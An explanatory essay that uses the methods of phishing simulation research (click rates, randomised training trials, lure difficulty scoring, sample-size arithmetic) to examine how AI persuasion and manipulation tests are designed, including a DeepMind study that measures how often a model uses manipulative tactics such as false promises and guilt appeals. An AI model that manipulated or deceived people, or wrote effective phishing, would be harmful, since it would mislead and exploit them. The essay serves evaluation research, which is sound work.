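# Measuring AI Persuasion and Deception with the Methods of Phishing Simulation Research

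## Phishing simulations and AI persuasion tests: what each one measures

In phishing, a fraudster poses as someone the recipient trusts, usually in an email, to get a password, a payment or a click on a harmful link. In a phishing simulation, an organisation sends its own staff a harmless fake phishing email to see how they respond. The usual measure is the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link.

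AI developers now have a similar measurement problem. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write persuasive text and hold persuasive conversations, and developers want to know how much a model can influence people and whether it does so by fair means. One way to test this is to have the model try to change the minds of paid participants. Phishing researchers began testing influence on real people, under safe conditions, about twenty years before AI developers did.

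### Origins

Aaron Ferguson designed one of the earliest simulations, run at the US Military Academy at West Point in spring 2004, and described it in EDUCAUSE's *Fostering E-Mail Security Awareness*. The organisers sent 512 randomly chosen cadets an email from an invented colonel about a problem with their grades. The colonel's office was supposedly on the seventh floor of a building that cadets visit fairly often and that has no seventh floor. Even so, 80% of the cadets clicked. They had not volunteered, whereas security exercises usually enlist willing participants, as Dodge and Ferguson's *Using Phishing for User Email Security Awareness* points out. By August 2005 New York state's chief information security officer had also run internal tests, according to Route Fifty's *Education is best defense for targeted phishing, CISOs say* (2005).

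University researchers wanted to measure how often phishing succeeds without relying on victims to admit it in surveys. In April 2005, for *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) collected Indiana University students' friendships from social network sites and sent students an email that seemed to come from a friend. The university's ethics committee had waived the requirement for consent. Of 487 recipients, 349 (72%) entered their real university password on a fake site. So did 15 (16%) of a comparison group of 94, whose email came from a stranger with a university address. In *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz (2006) found an average success rate of 11% in a related experiment on users of an online auction site.

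Vendors soon followed. Prince (2008), in *Security Service Tests Staff Vigilance Against Phishing Attacks*, reported on PhishMe, a new service that let companies phish their own employees. Wombat Security's press release *Wombat's PhishGuru Expands Anti-Phishing Training* (2010) announced the automated version of a system from Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone who fell for its fake email immediately saw a cartoon on how to avoid the next one. Teaching material shown at the moment of the click is called embedded training, and selling it is now a multi-billion dollar business.

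### A phishing simulation, step by step

Whoever runs a phishing simulation first has to choose the lure, meaning the particular message and cover story. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, examines a programme at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The programme used ten lures over eight months, including a password problem, a shared document, a traffic ticket and a change to the vacation policy.

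Email filters are designed to block phishing, so the security team has to put the fake email on a list of exceptions. In San Diego the team got this wrong for one group of employees in each of two months, and the filter quarantined nearly all of that group's emails. In two early months another wrong setting let Microsoft's software follow some of the links to inspect them, so the logs recorded clicks that no employee had made. Ho and colleagues dropped the quarantined groups, which would have made the staff look more careful than they were, and deleted the clicks from Microsoft's addresses, which would have made them look more careless.

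A click then opens a landing page. In San Diego, most clickers saw embedded training, while those in the comparison group saw a "page not found" error. Other programmes use a landing page that imitates a login form to record a second, more serious step. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company that sent 117,864 simulated emails to more than 14,000 employees over 15 months. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails, and on 4.14% they took what the researchers call a dangerous action, such as submitting a password or enabling macros (small programs inside a document) in an attachment.

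Nearly three quarters of clicks appear to have led to a more dangerous action, but that share is probably too high. Three of the eight emails carried attachments, and the company could not tell when someone merely opened one, so it counted a click on these emails only when someone enabled macros. The company also did not check whether the passwords were real. Jagatic and colleagues checked each password by passing it to the university's login service without storing it.

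The last step is reporting the email, which employees in Lain and colleagues' study could do with a button the company had added to their email program. Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), in *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, calculate both the click rate and the reporting rate as a share of everyone sent the email. That group includes people who may not have seen it, so a person who neither clicks nor reports may have spotted the trick or been on holiday. Lain and colleagues could not tell these cases apart because the company did not record who opened the email.

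### An AI persuasion test, step by step

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes a test that Google DeepMind ran on its model Gemini 3 Pro. In one version, participants from online crowd-work platforms believe they are trying out an AI investment service. They first give their opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, on how to divide an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one.

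Some participants then chat with the model for at least five exchanges, and the model has instructions to argue for one of the funds. A comparison group instead turns over cards with short written arguments that also lean towards one fund. The researchers are therefore comparing persuasion through conversation with persuasion through written text, and every participant is exposed to one or the other.

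Afterwards, the participants divide the money again. Among those who initially opposed the model's side, the researchers count how many crossed the midpoint of the scale. Among those who were initially neutral or in agreement, they count how many moved further toward the model's side. For each count, they report an odds ratio comparing the participants who chatted with the model to those who read the cards. Suppose 40% of the people who chatted changed sides and 25% of the card readers did. The odds are 40 to 60 and 25 to 75, so the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the conversation had no more effect than the cards.

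After the opinion stage, participants can ask to see a professional adviser about their own finances. They can also keep a small bonus ($1 in the American version) or stake it on the strategy they have just chosen. At the end, the researchers debrief participants, explaining the deception and telling them that no investment took place.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any influence on belief or action. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or impairs reasoning, and deception is manipulation by causing false beliefs. A fund salesman who shows a client honest figures is persuading. If he plays on the client's fear of a poor old age until the client stops looking at the figures, he is manipulating, and if he makes up the figures, he is deceiving. A phishing email is always deceptive because the sender lies about who they are. A model in a persuasion test may change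 someone's mind using only honest arguments, which is why Akbulut and colleagues use the term "persuasive" efficacy when they report how many people the model influenced.

Efficacy is how often an influence attempt changes people. It is the closest researchers can get to measuring a model's capability, meaning what it could do if someone seriously tried to use it for influence, but a low figure may only mean that the test failed to bring out the model's full ability. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues measure it as the share of the model's replies in the transcripts that contain at least one of eight listed tactics, such as false promises or appeals to guilt. A clumsy model may have high propensity but low efficacy, because it uses these tactics often without convincing anyone.

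Harm is separate from propensity and efficacy. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation always does some harm as a process, because it overrides a person's judgement, but that harm in the outcome requires the person to end up believing or doing something against their own interests. A phishing simulation measures little besides efficacy. It does not measure propensity, because a security officer made the lure deceptive on purpose, or harm in the outcome, because the organisers have removed consequences such as a stolen password or an emptied account.

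### What each test holds fixed

In a phishing simulation, a company usually sends the same email to all its staff and uses the click rate to judge how alert they are, which department needs help, and whether last year's training worked. An AI evaluation measures the message writer instead, and randomly assigns people from one pool to keep the population constant. The evaluator wants to know how effective the lure is, which the company treats as a nuisance variable.

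Phishing researchers have found that click rates depend heavily on the lure. Greene, Steves and colleagues (2018), in *User Context*, followed one unit of about 70 people at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Over 12 exercises, the share of staff who clicked ranged from 1.6% to 49.3%. At the San Diego hospital, the weakest lure caught 1.82% of recipients and the strongest, about vacation policy, caught 30.80%. Another lure about staff benefits, on open enrolment, caught only 7.62%. Month-to-month changes in the staff's alertness could not plausibly explain these differences.

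Click rates also depend on who receives the email and how it is delivered. In Lain and colleagues' study, employees who mostly used a single specialised program, such as shop staff at a till, clicked more often than office workers. The company also put a warning banner on some of the emails, which were otherwise the same. The third of employees who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times, while the two groups who saw one, each also a third of employees, clicked 1,427 and 1,289 times.

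The table below uses invented data to show what happens when all of this is combined into one number. Writers A and B send 1,000 emails in each campaign, and B is the better writer.

| Campaign | Writer | Topic | Recipients | Delivery | Click rate (of emails sent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Password reset | Office staff | All reach the inbox | 4% |
| 2 | B | Password reset | Office staff | All reach the inbox | 6% |
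| 3 | A | Vacation policy | Office staff | All reach the inbox | 24% |
| 4 | B | Password reset | Shop staff | All reach the inbox | 9% |
| 5 | B | Password reset | Office staff | Filter stops half | 3% |

Only campaigns 1 and 2 allow a fair comparison of the writers. Comparing campaign 3 with campaign 2 would make A look four times as good as B, and campaign 5 makes B look worse than A because of a filter. Dividing by emails delivered would correct the result for campaign 5, since 30 clicks on 500 delivered emails is 6% again, but no choice of denominator would correct the others.

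The factors in these columns are not fully separate in practice. Greene and colleagues found that clicking depended on the fit between the email's story and the person's own work, so a fake invoice is a good lure for somebody who handles invoices. How to treat the topic column depends on who chooses the topic. It is part of the test conditions if the evaluator gives every writer the same one, but if the model picks its own, the test should credit a good choice as part of the model's skill.

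Keeping test conditions constant is hard in practice. West Point's click rate fell from 80% in 2004 to 28% of about 1,000 cadets in autumn 2005, but Government Executive's *Hooked by Hackers* (2006) noted that both the cadets and the test emails had become more sophisticated. Greene and colleagues had a cleaner case, in which the same unit received an identical package-delivery email three times. The email fooled 28.6% of recipients the first time, 12.2% the second and 7.7% the third. In a unit of 70, the number fell from about 20 people to about five, in a workplace that lost nearly 9% of its staff each year. The drop may reflect training, or people may have recognised the email.

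### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

Both kinds of test use unsuspecting targets. Employees may know that their organisation runs phishing simulations, but not that a particular email is one. Participants in the DeepMind test know that they are in a study but are mistaken about its purpose, so they are less unsuspecting than the employees but still do not brace against a persuader. Both tests also record what people do, such as clicking a link or staking money, which is better evidence than their own estimates of how easily they would be fooled.

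The writer of a phishing email has to guess in advance what will work, whereas a model in conversation can respond to objections. Participants in the persuasion test must also stay for five exchanges, while an employee who deletes an email unread still counts in the denominator of the click rate. Clicks as a share of emails opened would be a closer equivalent, but researchers often cannot calculate that rate.

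The larger difficulty is that a click and a changed belief are different outcomes. Schneier (2017), in *Spear Phishing Attacks*, reprinted the abstract of an experiment by Zinaida Benenson, Freya Gassmann and Robert Landwirth, who sent over 1,200 students a link to party pictures from a nonexistent person. Curiosity was the most common reason given for clicking (34%), and only 16% thought they might know the sender. In Greene and colleagues' unit, people who clicked worried about seeming unresponsive. Any of these people could have clicked without believing the message. An AI persuasion test has the opposite problem, since a participant can move a slider from 40 to 60 and never act on the change, which is the reason for adding the bonus.

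### Internal, ecological and external validity

A test has internal validity if its result has the cause the tester thinks it has. Three days before the West Point test email about grades, the academy's commandant had sent a genuine email to the senior cadets only, asking them to come in and check their grade reports. Ferguson's team did not know this, so a high click rate among seniors could have come from the commandant's email rather than the lure. Ferguson judged that the genuine email had made little difference, because the middle two classes clicked at about the same rate as the seniors.

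Ecological validity is how closely a test's setting and task resemble the situation it is meant to represent. In a 2005 report by the company MailFrontier, people identified 83% of phishing emails correctly but only 52% of legitimate ones. The company concluded that people assume an email is fake when in doubt, but Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz argued that it had shown only that people are suspicious when they know they are taking a test. AI persuasion tests have a similar problem. In DeepMind's task on public policy, participants could not leave the browser window, so that they would not discover that the charity asking for their money was fictitious. This kept them from looking things up, which is a main defence against being misled outside a laboratory.

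External validity is whether a result carries over to other people, places and messages. The West Point test was realistic, since it reached cadets in their own inboxes three weeks before the end of the semester, when they pay attention to emails about grades. But cadets learn to carry out any request in an email from a colonel, and few civilians take orders from one. Ferguson called extrapolation to the general population "ambitious at best" and blamed the small sample. The larger problem was that everyone in the sample was a cadet. A random sample of 512 is enough to estimate the rate for West Point to within about four percentage points, but even ten times as many cadets would not show how civilians respond.

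## Randomised trials with employees: what a click rate can and cannot show

West Point tested one email on one kind of recipient. UC San Diego Health sent ten lures to a more varied staff and ran its phishing programme as a randomised trial, which let Ho and colleagues separate the effect of training from that of the lures. The trial covered 19,789 full-time employees, from nurses to accountants, over eight months of 2023.

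Ordinary simulation records cannot show whether embedded training works, because only people who click receive it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from 17 campaigns at a large university. Employees who clicked on one email, and so saw the training page, clicked on the next one 20.04% of the time, compared with 9.25% for those who had not clicked. The first group's rate was probably higher because they were already more prone to click, not because the training doubled their risk.

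### The San Diego trial

The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of roughly 3,950. In four of them, anyone who clicked saw training. One group got a fixed page of general tips, and another worked through questions about a sample email. The other two got the same formats, but based on the email they had just clicked on. In the fifth group, the comparison group, anyone who clicked saw only an error page.

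Within each group, the hospital sent the lures in four different orders. If everyone had received the same email each month, a fall in clicks caused by weaker lures late in the year would have looked like learning. Ho and colleagues suspect this happened in some earlier studies, which tracked falling click rates without a comparison group.

Averaged over the ten lures, the trained groups clicked on about 12% of the emails sent and the comparison group on about 14%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The gap depended on the lure. For an email about a stolen login, the click rate was 1.0% to 1.3% in the trained groups and 3.4% in the comparison group. For one about vacation policy, it was 29.9% to 32.0% in the trained groups and 31.0% in the comparison group. No training format had the lowest click rate on every lure.

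Ho and colleagues also fitted a model that adjusted for the lure, the month, the order of the emails and each person's earlier failures. It gave an odds ratio of 0.905 (95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950), so training cut the odds of a click by 9.5%. That would lower a click rate of 13.8% to about 12.6%. Adjusting for earlier failures may hide part of the benefit, since effective training would itself have prevented some of them. The university's own article, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* (UC San Diego), reports a 2% lower likelihood of clicking, but that figure is a rounded difference in percentage points.

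The 1.7 points are the effect of being enrolled in a training programme, and few enrolled people got much training. In a typical exercise, only the roughly 10% of employees who clicked saw the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. They completed their first session about as rarely as later ones, so fatigue does not seem to explain the low completion rate.

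Employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing later simulations than those who started one but didn't finish. Completing static training was not linked to lower odds. Ho and colleagues take this contrast as some evidence that the interactive training taught people something, because if careful people were simply more likely to finish, the same pattern should have appeared in both formats. But finishing the interactive training required answering every question, while finishing the static training only required pressing a button at the bottom of a page. The two groups of finishers may therefore have been different kinds of people, and random assignment doesn't rule this out because employees decided for themselves whether to finish.

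The hospital's annual security course made no visible difference either. All staff had to take it, so there was no untrained group, but their due dates were spread over the year. People who had taken the course in the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue. Lain and colleagues had also found no benefit from voluntary embedded training.

### Filters and link scanners

In San Diego, the filter wrongly quarantined emails to about a quarter of the comparison group in each of the two months, and to no one in the trained groups. Suppose that 12% of the comparison group and 10% of the trained groups would have clicked if every email had arrived. If a quarter of the comparison group never gets the email, its click rate drops to 9%, and training appears to do harm. One wrong filter setting can therefore reverse the result when the true effect is 1.7 points.

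Link scanners, such as the Microsoft software that followed links in San Diego, cause the opposite error by adding clicks that nobody made. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, which reports a trial at an American financial technology company, Rozema and Davis (2025) write that email gateways, antivirus programs and browser extensions can all add such clicks. They could not rule them out in their own data, but argue that their large sample limits the effect. A large sample reduces random error but not this bias, because a scanner that opens 4% of links will do so in a sample of any size.

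If scanners open links at the same rate in every group, they barely change the difference in click rates that a randomised trial measures, but they do shrink the ratio. True rates of 8% and 6% would be recorded as about 11.7% and 9.8%, and the ratio would fall from 1.33 to 1.20. A comparison of writers is more easily biased, because security software may rate one writer's emails as more suspicious and open more of their links. Deleting clicks by network address, as Ho and colleagues did, removes only the clicks of scanners whose addresses the tester can recognise.

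Exempting the emails from the filter also means the click rate describes only emails that have reached an inbox. Suppose two writers each get clicks on 10% of delivered emails, but a normal filter would stop 90% of the first writer's emails and 50% of the second's. Out of 100 emails sent, the first writer would get one click and the second would get five.

### A trial with a small comparison group

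Low engagement is a weaker explanation for the result of Rozema and Davis's trial, because the company required staff to complete their training before the test. One group of 6,023 employees watched videos and took a quiz. Another 6,026 did the same and then practised on sample emails. A comparison group of 462 received no training until after the study. Each of the 12,511 employees then received one simulated phishing email.

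The click rates, as a share of emails delivered, were 10.6% after videos alone, 10.4% after videos and practice, and 9.8% in the comparison group. The differences were not statistically significant, and Rozema and Davis conclude that the training was ineffective.

The comparison group is too small to support that conclusion. Regulations obliged the company to train nearly everyone, which left only 462 people untrained. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of training therefore runs from a click rate about 2 percentage points lower to one about 3.5 points higher. A benefit as large as San Diego's is well within that range. The trial compares the two kinds of training more precisely, because both of those groups were large. Adding practice changed the click rate by 0.2 points, plus or minus about 1.1.

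The effect of training could also differ by lure, which an overall average would not show. The estimated effect was better on hard lures than on easy ones by more than nine points. Rozema and Davis count this pattern as unsupported, although its p-value of 0.014 would be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Still, only about 170 people in the comparison group can have received a hard lure, so the pattern should be tested in a larger trial before anyone relies on it.

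### Rating a lure before sending it

Security chiefs struggle to justify their training budgets when click rates jump with every new lure. Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019), in *A Phish Scale*, warned that even a low click rate may only mean that the emails were too easy to spot, irrelevant to most staff, or too similar to earlier ones. They proposed rating each email's difficulty in advance using the NIST Phish Scale, named after their employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

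Dawkins and Jacobs set out the current version, which has two parts. A rater first counts the cues in the email, meaning features that could reveal it as phishing or draw the reader in. There are 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, links that hide their true address, generic greetings and time pressure. Each instance counts separately, so five grammatical errors are five cues.

The rater then judges how well the story fits the recipients' work, which the scale calls premise alignment. The rater gives four scores, each an even number from 0 to 8, for how closely the email imitates a real workplace process, how relevant it is to the recipients' jobs, how well it matches current events, and how much people would worry about the consequences of not clicking. The rater adds these and subtracts a fifth score for any training or warnings the recipients have had about this kind of trick. A total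 of 10 or less means weak alignment, 11 to 17 medium, and 18 or more strong.

| Cues | Weak fit | Medium fit | Strong fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few (1–8) | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some (9–14) | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many (15 or more) | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

For example, an invented email about a new vacation policy, sent in May, might contain six cues. A rater might give it 8 for looking like a normal notice from human resources, 6 for relevance, 4 for timing and 2 for worry, then subtract 4 for past training. The total is 16, a medium fit. With so few cues, the email counts as very difficult to detect.

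Steves and colleagues tested the NIST Phish Scale on only seven exercises. Rozema and Davis had security staff use it to sort 19 lures, and found click rates of 7.0% for easy lures, 8.7% for medium and 15.0% for hard. The eight-point difference between easy and hard lures is far larger than any difference between their training groups.

The researchers call this the first large-scale validation of the scale, but their difficulty labels do not follow its rules. Three of the emails, about an undelivered message, a non-compliant device and a performance review, each scored 16 cues and a strong fit, yet the raters labelled them easy, medium and hard respectively. They also gave a hard label to a vague email about software vulnerabilities with 18 cues and a weak fit, which the scale puts in its least difficult class. The trial shows that experienced staff can partly predict which lures will work,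 but not that the scale's scoring rules account for their success.

The cue count also has a weakness, because it includes time pressure and apparent messages from the boss. Adding these to an email makes it rate as easier to detect, even though attackers use them because they work. Steves and colleagues acknowledge that the same feature can deceive one reader and alert another, and they expected later versions to weight the cues.

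An evaluator comparing AI models could use the fit score to check that the assigned topics are equally promising. Correcting for the cue count would be a mistake, because writing a plausible email with few cues is part of the skill the evaluator wants to measure.

### What reporting rates add

Most simulated phishing emails draw neither a click nor a report. At Hydari and colleagues' university, employees clicked on 12.47% of the emails delivered and reported 5.62%, so at least 82% drew neither response. In the campaigns that tracked opening, employees opened 35.15% of the emails, so most of those that drew no response were probably unread. Opening is hard to measure, however, because some email programs block the hidden images that record it.

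Reporting rates can help distinguish recognition from inattention. If the click rate halves while the reporting rate doubles, staff have probably become better at spotting phishing. If both halve, staff may just be reading less email. Some people click, realise their mistake and then report the email, so Hydari and colleagues count reports without a click separately.

A report can also protect other people if it comes early enough for the security team to remove the email from their inboxes before they click. In Rozema and Davis's trial, half of the reports came within 21 minutes. For 9 of the 17 lures that drew both clicks and reports, the first report came before the first click. Automatic scanners could badly distort this comparison, because a single scanner visit seconds after delivery would count as the first click.

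Reporting rates are incomplete too. Some employees phone the help desk instead of pressing the report button, and Ho and colleagues left reporting out of their study because the hospital had several channels for it. Reporting is also concentrated in a few people. At Hydari and colleagues' university, employees who had reported one email reported the next 42.63% of the time, compared with 4.11% for everyone else. And someone who reported every email would get a perfect score in a phishing simulation.

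An AI persuasion test could collect the equivalent of phishing reports by letting participants flag replies as manipulative. Two models might change the same number of minds but differ in how often people notice the manipulation. But seeing a button for flagging manipulation leads participants to expect it, which makes them warier than they would be in ordinary use. Employees see their reporting button every day, so its presence doesn't make them suspect a particular email.

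### How many lures a fair comparison needs

The San Diego trial could measure a small training effect because every group received the same lures, so differences between lures did not affect the comparison between groups. If two writers are compared on different lures, those differences are mixed in with any difference between the writers. The table lists the ten lures by type of story.

| Story | Lure | Recipients | Click rate (of emails sent) |
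|---|---|---|---|
| Account trouble | Outlook password | 4,931 | 1.82% |
| Account trouble | Stolen login | 12,720 | 1.85% |
| Shared document | OneDrive file | 15,683 | 8.99% |
| Shared document | Medical file | 18,438 | 9.20% |
| Shared document | DocuSign request | 23,526 | 9.63% |
| Staff benefits | Open enrolment | 14,691 | 7.62% |
| Staff benefits | Vacation policy | 17,923 | 30.80% |
| Workplace rules | Building evacuation | 17,359 | 10.33% |
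| Workplace rules | Dress code | 4,954 | 27.65% |
| Traffic fine | Speeding ticket | 17,676 | 18.60% |

The ten rates have a standard deviation of about 9.9 points. Very little of this comes from chance in who clicked. Each lure had nearly 5,000 recipients or more, so chance moves a rate by at most about 0.6 points.

Suppose an evaluator tests one lure from each of two equally skilled writers, whose lures would have the same average click rate in the long run. Each result has a standard deviation of 9.9 points. The variances of independent results add, so the difference between the two results has a standard deviation of √(9.9² + 9.9²), or about 14 points. Among the San Diego lures, 18 of the 45 possible pairs differ by ten points or more, which gives a sense of how often such a test would mislead.

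Averaging over more lures reduces the error. With n lures per writer, the standard error of the difference, meaning the difference's typical size when the writers are equally good, is about 14/√n points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 50 lures per writer. The next table shows the effect of dividing each writer's 5,000 recipients among more lures.

| Lures per writer | Recipients per lure | Standard error of the difference |
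|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 14.1 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 6.3 points |
| 10 | 500 | 4.5 points |
| 50 | 100 | 2.1 points |

Doubling the recipients in the first row to 10,000 would leave the error at 14.1 points. With 50 lures per writer, a gap between the writers must still be about four points before it can be distinguished from chance. Detecting a gap as small as San Diego's training effect would take roughly 270 lures per writer.

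All this assumes that each writer's lures are random draws from a pool as varied as San Diego's. The hospital picked its lures from one vendor's library, not at random, and they use only five kinds of story. Ten lures also give only a rough estimate of the spread in click rates. If click rates followed a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 18 points, which would put the number of lures needed between about 23 and 165.

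Other collections of lures fall inside that range. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues sent 31 lures to about 1,300 employees of 20 companies, and each lure caught between 0% and 36% of recipients. The standard deviation was 6.7 points, which implies about 23 lures per writer for an error of 2 points. But that error is large against an average rate of only 5%. To match San Diego's precision relative to the average rate, each writer would need about 140 lures. Ten click rates on a NIST slide range from 3.2% to 49.3%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, which implies about 130 lures per writer for an error of 2 points.

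Giving both writers the same topics should reduce the number, because a strong topic then helps both equally. But the topics have to match closely. The building evacuation and dress code emails both announced workplace rules, yet their click rates differ by 17 points. Within the five kinds of story, click rates still have a standard deviation of about 9 points. The San Diego data cannot show how much an exact match would reduce the number, because no two writers there worked on the same topic.

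An evaluator might ask two AI models for one phishing email each, send each email to 5,000 people, and find click rates of 20% and 8%. This would show beyond reasonable doubt that the first email is more effective, but it would be very weak evidence about which model writes better. Asking each model for fifty versions of the same password email would not help much, because the versions would probably be as similar as San Diego's two account emails, whose click rates were almost identical.

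Persuasion tests based on conversation have the same problem with topics. In Google DeepMind's investment task, the model's words differ from one participant to the next, but everyone discusses the same two funds. Adding participants would show more precisely how well a model argues about those funds, but not how well it argues about diets or elections. Evaluators can't use the phishing figures to decide how many topics such a test needs, because opinions may vary more or less across topics than clicks do across lures. To find out, they can run a pilot on a dozen or more topics and calculate the margin of error from the differences between topics as well as between participants.

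## Long-running employee studies: repeated exposure and advance warning

A fair comparison of two phishing writers takes dozens of lures, and an organisation with a fixed number of staff has to send them to the same people repeatedly. Over time, some of those people learn to spot phishing, some become suspicious of every email, some stop paying attention, and some leave and are replaced. The click rate in month twelve can therefore differ from the rate in month one for reasons unrelated to the emails.

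### How failures add up

A single phishing test shows how many employees clicked, but not whether the same people would click every time. Suppose 10% of staff at each of two companies click on each simulated email. If the same people always click at the first company, only 10% of its staff will have clicked at least once after eight emails. If everyone at the second company has a 10% chance of clicking each time, regardless of past clicks, about 57% will have clicked at least once.

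UC San Diego Health was much closer to the second company. In the first month, 9.7% of its employees clicked. By the end of the eighth month, Ho and colleagues report, 56% had failed at least one test by clicking, 25.9% at least two, 9.8% at least three and 3.5% at least four. These shares add up to an average of roughly 0.95 failures per person, because someone who failed three times is counted in three of them.

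An average of 0.95 failures per person over eight emails is a failure rate of 11.9% per email. If everyone were equally prone to click and each result were independent of the last, a person would avoid failing a single email with probability 0.881, and all eight with probability 0.881⁸, or about 0.36. About 64% of people would therefore fail at least once. The table extends the calculation to repeated failures.

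| Failed at least | Actual share of staff | Expected share if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 56.0% | 63.7% |
| Twice | 25.9% | 24.5% |
| Three times | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| Four times | 3.5% | 0.9% |

Fewer people failed at least once than would be expected if failures were independent, but nearly four times as many as expected failed at least four times. Failures are therefore concentrated in some people. Staff turnover explains little of this. Employees received about 7.5 emails each on average, and the emails they missed could account for at most about two points of the eight-point gap in the first row. Differences between lures don't explain the gap either, since they would slightly raise the expected share of people who fail at least once.

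The clustering is mild, however. The tenth of staff who failed three or more times produced only about a third of all clicks, so about two thirds would have remained even if the hospital had stopped all of these people from clicking.

A single test therefore greatly understates how many people will eventually click, but the obvious corrections overstate it. Multiplying 11.9% by eight gives 95%, which counts repeat clickers several times. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each email and subtracting the result from 100% gives 64%, which is still too high because clicks are concentrated among the same people. The same method applied to the first month's 9.7% gives the correct figure of 56%, but only because that month's emails drew fewer clicks than average, which happened to cancel the error from clustering. A reliable forecast requires records that follow individuals through several tests.

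### Repeat clickers

Lain and colleagues found similar clustering over the eight emails of their 15-month study. Of the 14,733 employees, 32.1% clicked at least once and 9.8% at least twice. If clicks were independent, those shares would be 37% and 7%. The company caused part of this clustering by showing warning banners to only two thirds of the staff. Allowing for the banners lowers the expected share with at least one click to about 35%, still above the actual 32.1%.

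Some studies report a sharper divide between people who click and people who don't. In the three trials of *Going spear phishing*, many participants clicked on every link or on none, whether or not they had received training. *Avoiding the Hook* (Sutter, Bozkir and colleagues, 2022) ran 144 different simulations with 31,940 participants, and 66% of users never fell for a credential-phishing email, even after twelve weeks of simulations.

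Employees who had clicked on the previous email had a click rate 10.8 percentage points higher than those who had not. This may be because some people are persistently careless, busy or unfamiliar with computers, or because clicking itself changes what people do next. Hydari and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by reweighting the data so that clickers and non-clickers had similar histories, and by adjusting for each person's lasting tendency to click. They estimate that a click, together with the training page it opened, raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

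That is between an eighth and two thirds of the original gap. Hydari and colleagues conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people, which fits the lower end of their range better. The effect of a previous click was larger when consecutive emails used similar persuasive cues, so clicking did not seem to teach people to recognise those cues.

Counts of repeat clickers can also make training look better than it is. Tóth and colleagues found that about 70% of employees who fell for one email did not fall for another, and described those who received feedback as 70% less likely to repeat the mistake. But when failures are rare, most people who fail once will not fail again, even if they learn nothing. Participants received about ten emails each and failed 5.1% of them. If everyone had a constant 5.1% chance of failing each email, 78% of those who failed once would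 not fail again.

### A training page that backfired

Lain and colleagues also tested embedded training over the 15 months. A random half of the staff saw a training page if they went beyond clicking and did something dangerous, such as entering a password, and the other half did not. The half with training clicked 3,593 times and took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 3,087 clicks and 2,155 dangerous actions in the half without. The page could only affect what people did after their first failure, so the number of repeat clickers is more informative. There were 801 in the half with training and 647 in the half without.

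The researchers sent a questionnaire to 1,000 employees to find out why, and 151 completed it. Among those who remembered the training page, 43% said seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the IT department had just stopped a real attack. These answers come from a small group of volunteers and do not show that feeling safe caused anyone to click.

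In a related result, Hydari and colleagues found that one click was more likely to lead to another among employees who engaged with the training page than among those who dismissed it. They suggest that a mistake without consequences can embolden people. The effect largely disappeared when the page explained the emotions or mental shortcuts involved, or clearly urged people to report suspicious emails.

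Embedded training does not always backfire. It had a small benefit in San Diego, and other researchers have also found that it can help. Bender, Horn and colleagues (2024) tested feedback at the moment of the click on around 11,000 employees of a large American corporation and concluded in *Phishing feedback* that it improves security. The content of the training page and how people interpret it may explain some of the disagreement between studies. The time between tests may explain more, because a failed test also reminds people that phishing exists.

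### The lesson or the reminder

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate the effect of training content from the effect of this reminder. They worked with a Swiss company that sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees over about six weeks in 2021. Some employees who entered login details saw a training page at once. Others received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, which warned that a second failure would mean compulsory training but gave no advice on spotting phishing. Employees in the comparison group were not told that they had failed.

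The table covers the employees who fell for at least one email, and shows how many fell for two or all three.

| Response to a failure | Employees who failed | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Warning email and training page | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| Training the next day | 146 | 13.7% | 0.0% |

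The warning email worked at least as well as the training page, and adding the page to it brought no significant benefit. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder. Interviews with 25 employees support this. Almost all said they had not read the training material, often because they closed the page once they realized the phishing email was a test. Many valued being reminded periodically to stay alert.

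This conclusion rests on small numbers, since 7.9% and 0.7% correspond to ten people and one person. The study also had no group that received only a reminder. Every reminder came with either teaching material or a threat, so fear of the manager could explain why the warning email worked. Sutter and colleagues' results still support the conclusion, because participants offered training material clicked less than those who were not, even though most participants never completed a training course.

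### Advance warning

*Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019) tested a reminder that contained no threat and almost no instruction. In the experiment, 10,929 employees of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs received a fake email that appeared to come from the IT department and said their mailbox was full. One group had received three illustrated emails about phishing in the preceding weeks, the last of them twelve days earlier. Another had received a different simulated phishing email forty days earlier. On the evening of that earlier email, the ministry told everyone in the group, including those who had not clicked, that it was fake, but not how they could have recognised it. A third group received both treatments, and a comparison group received neither.

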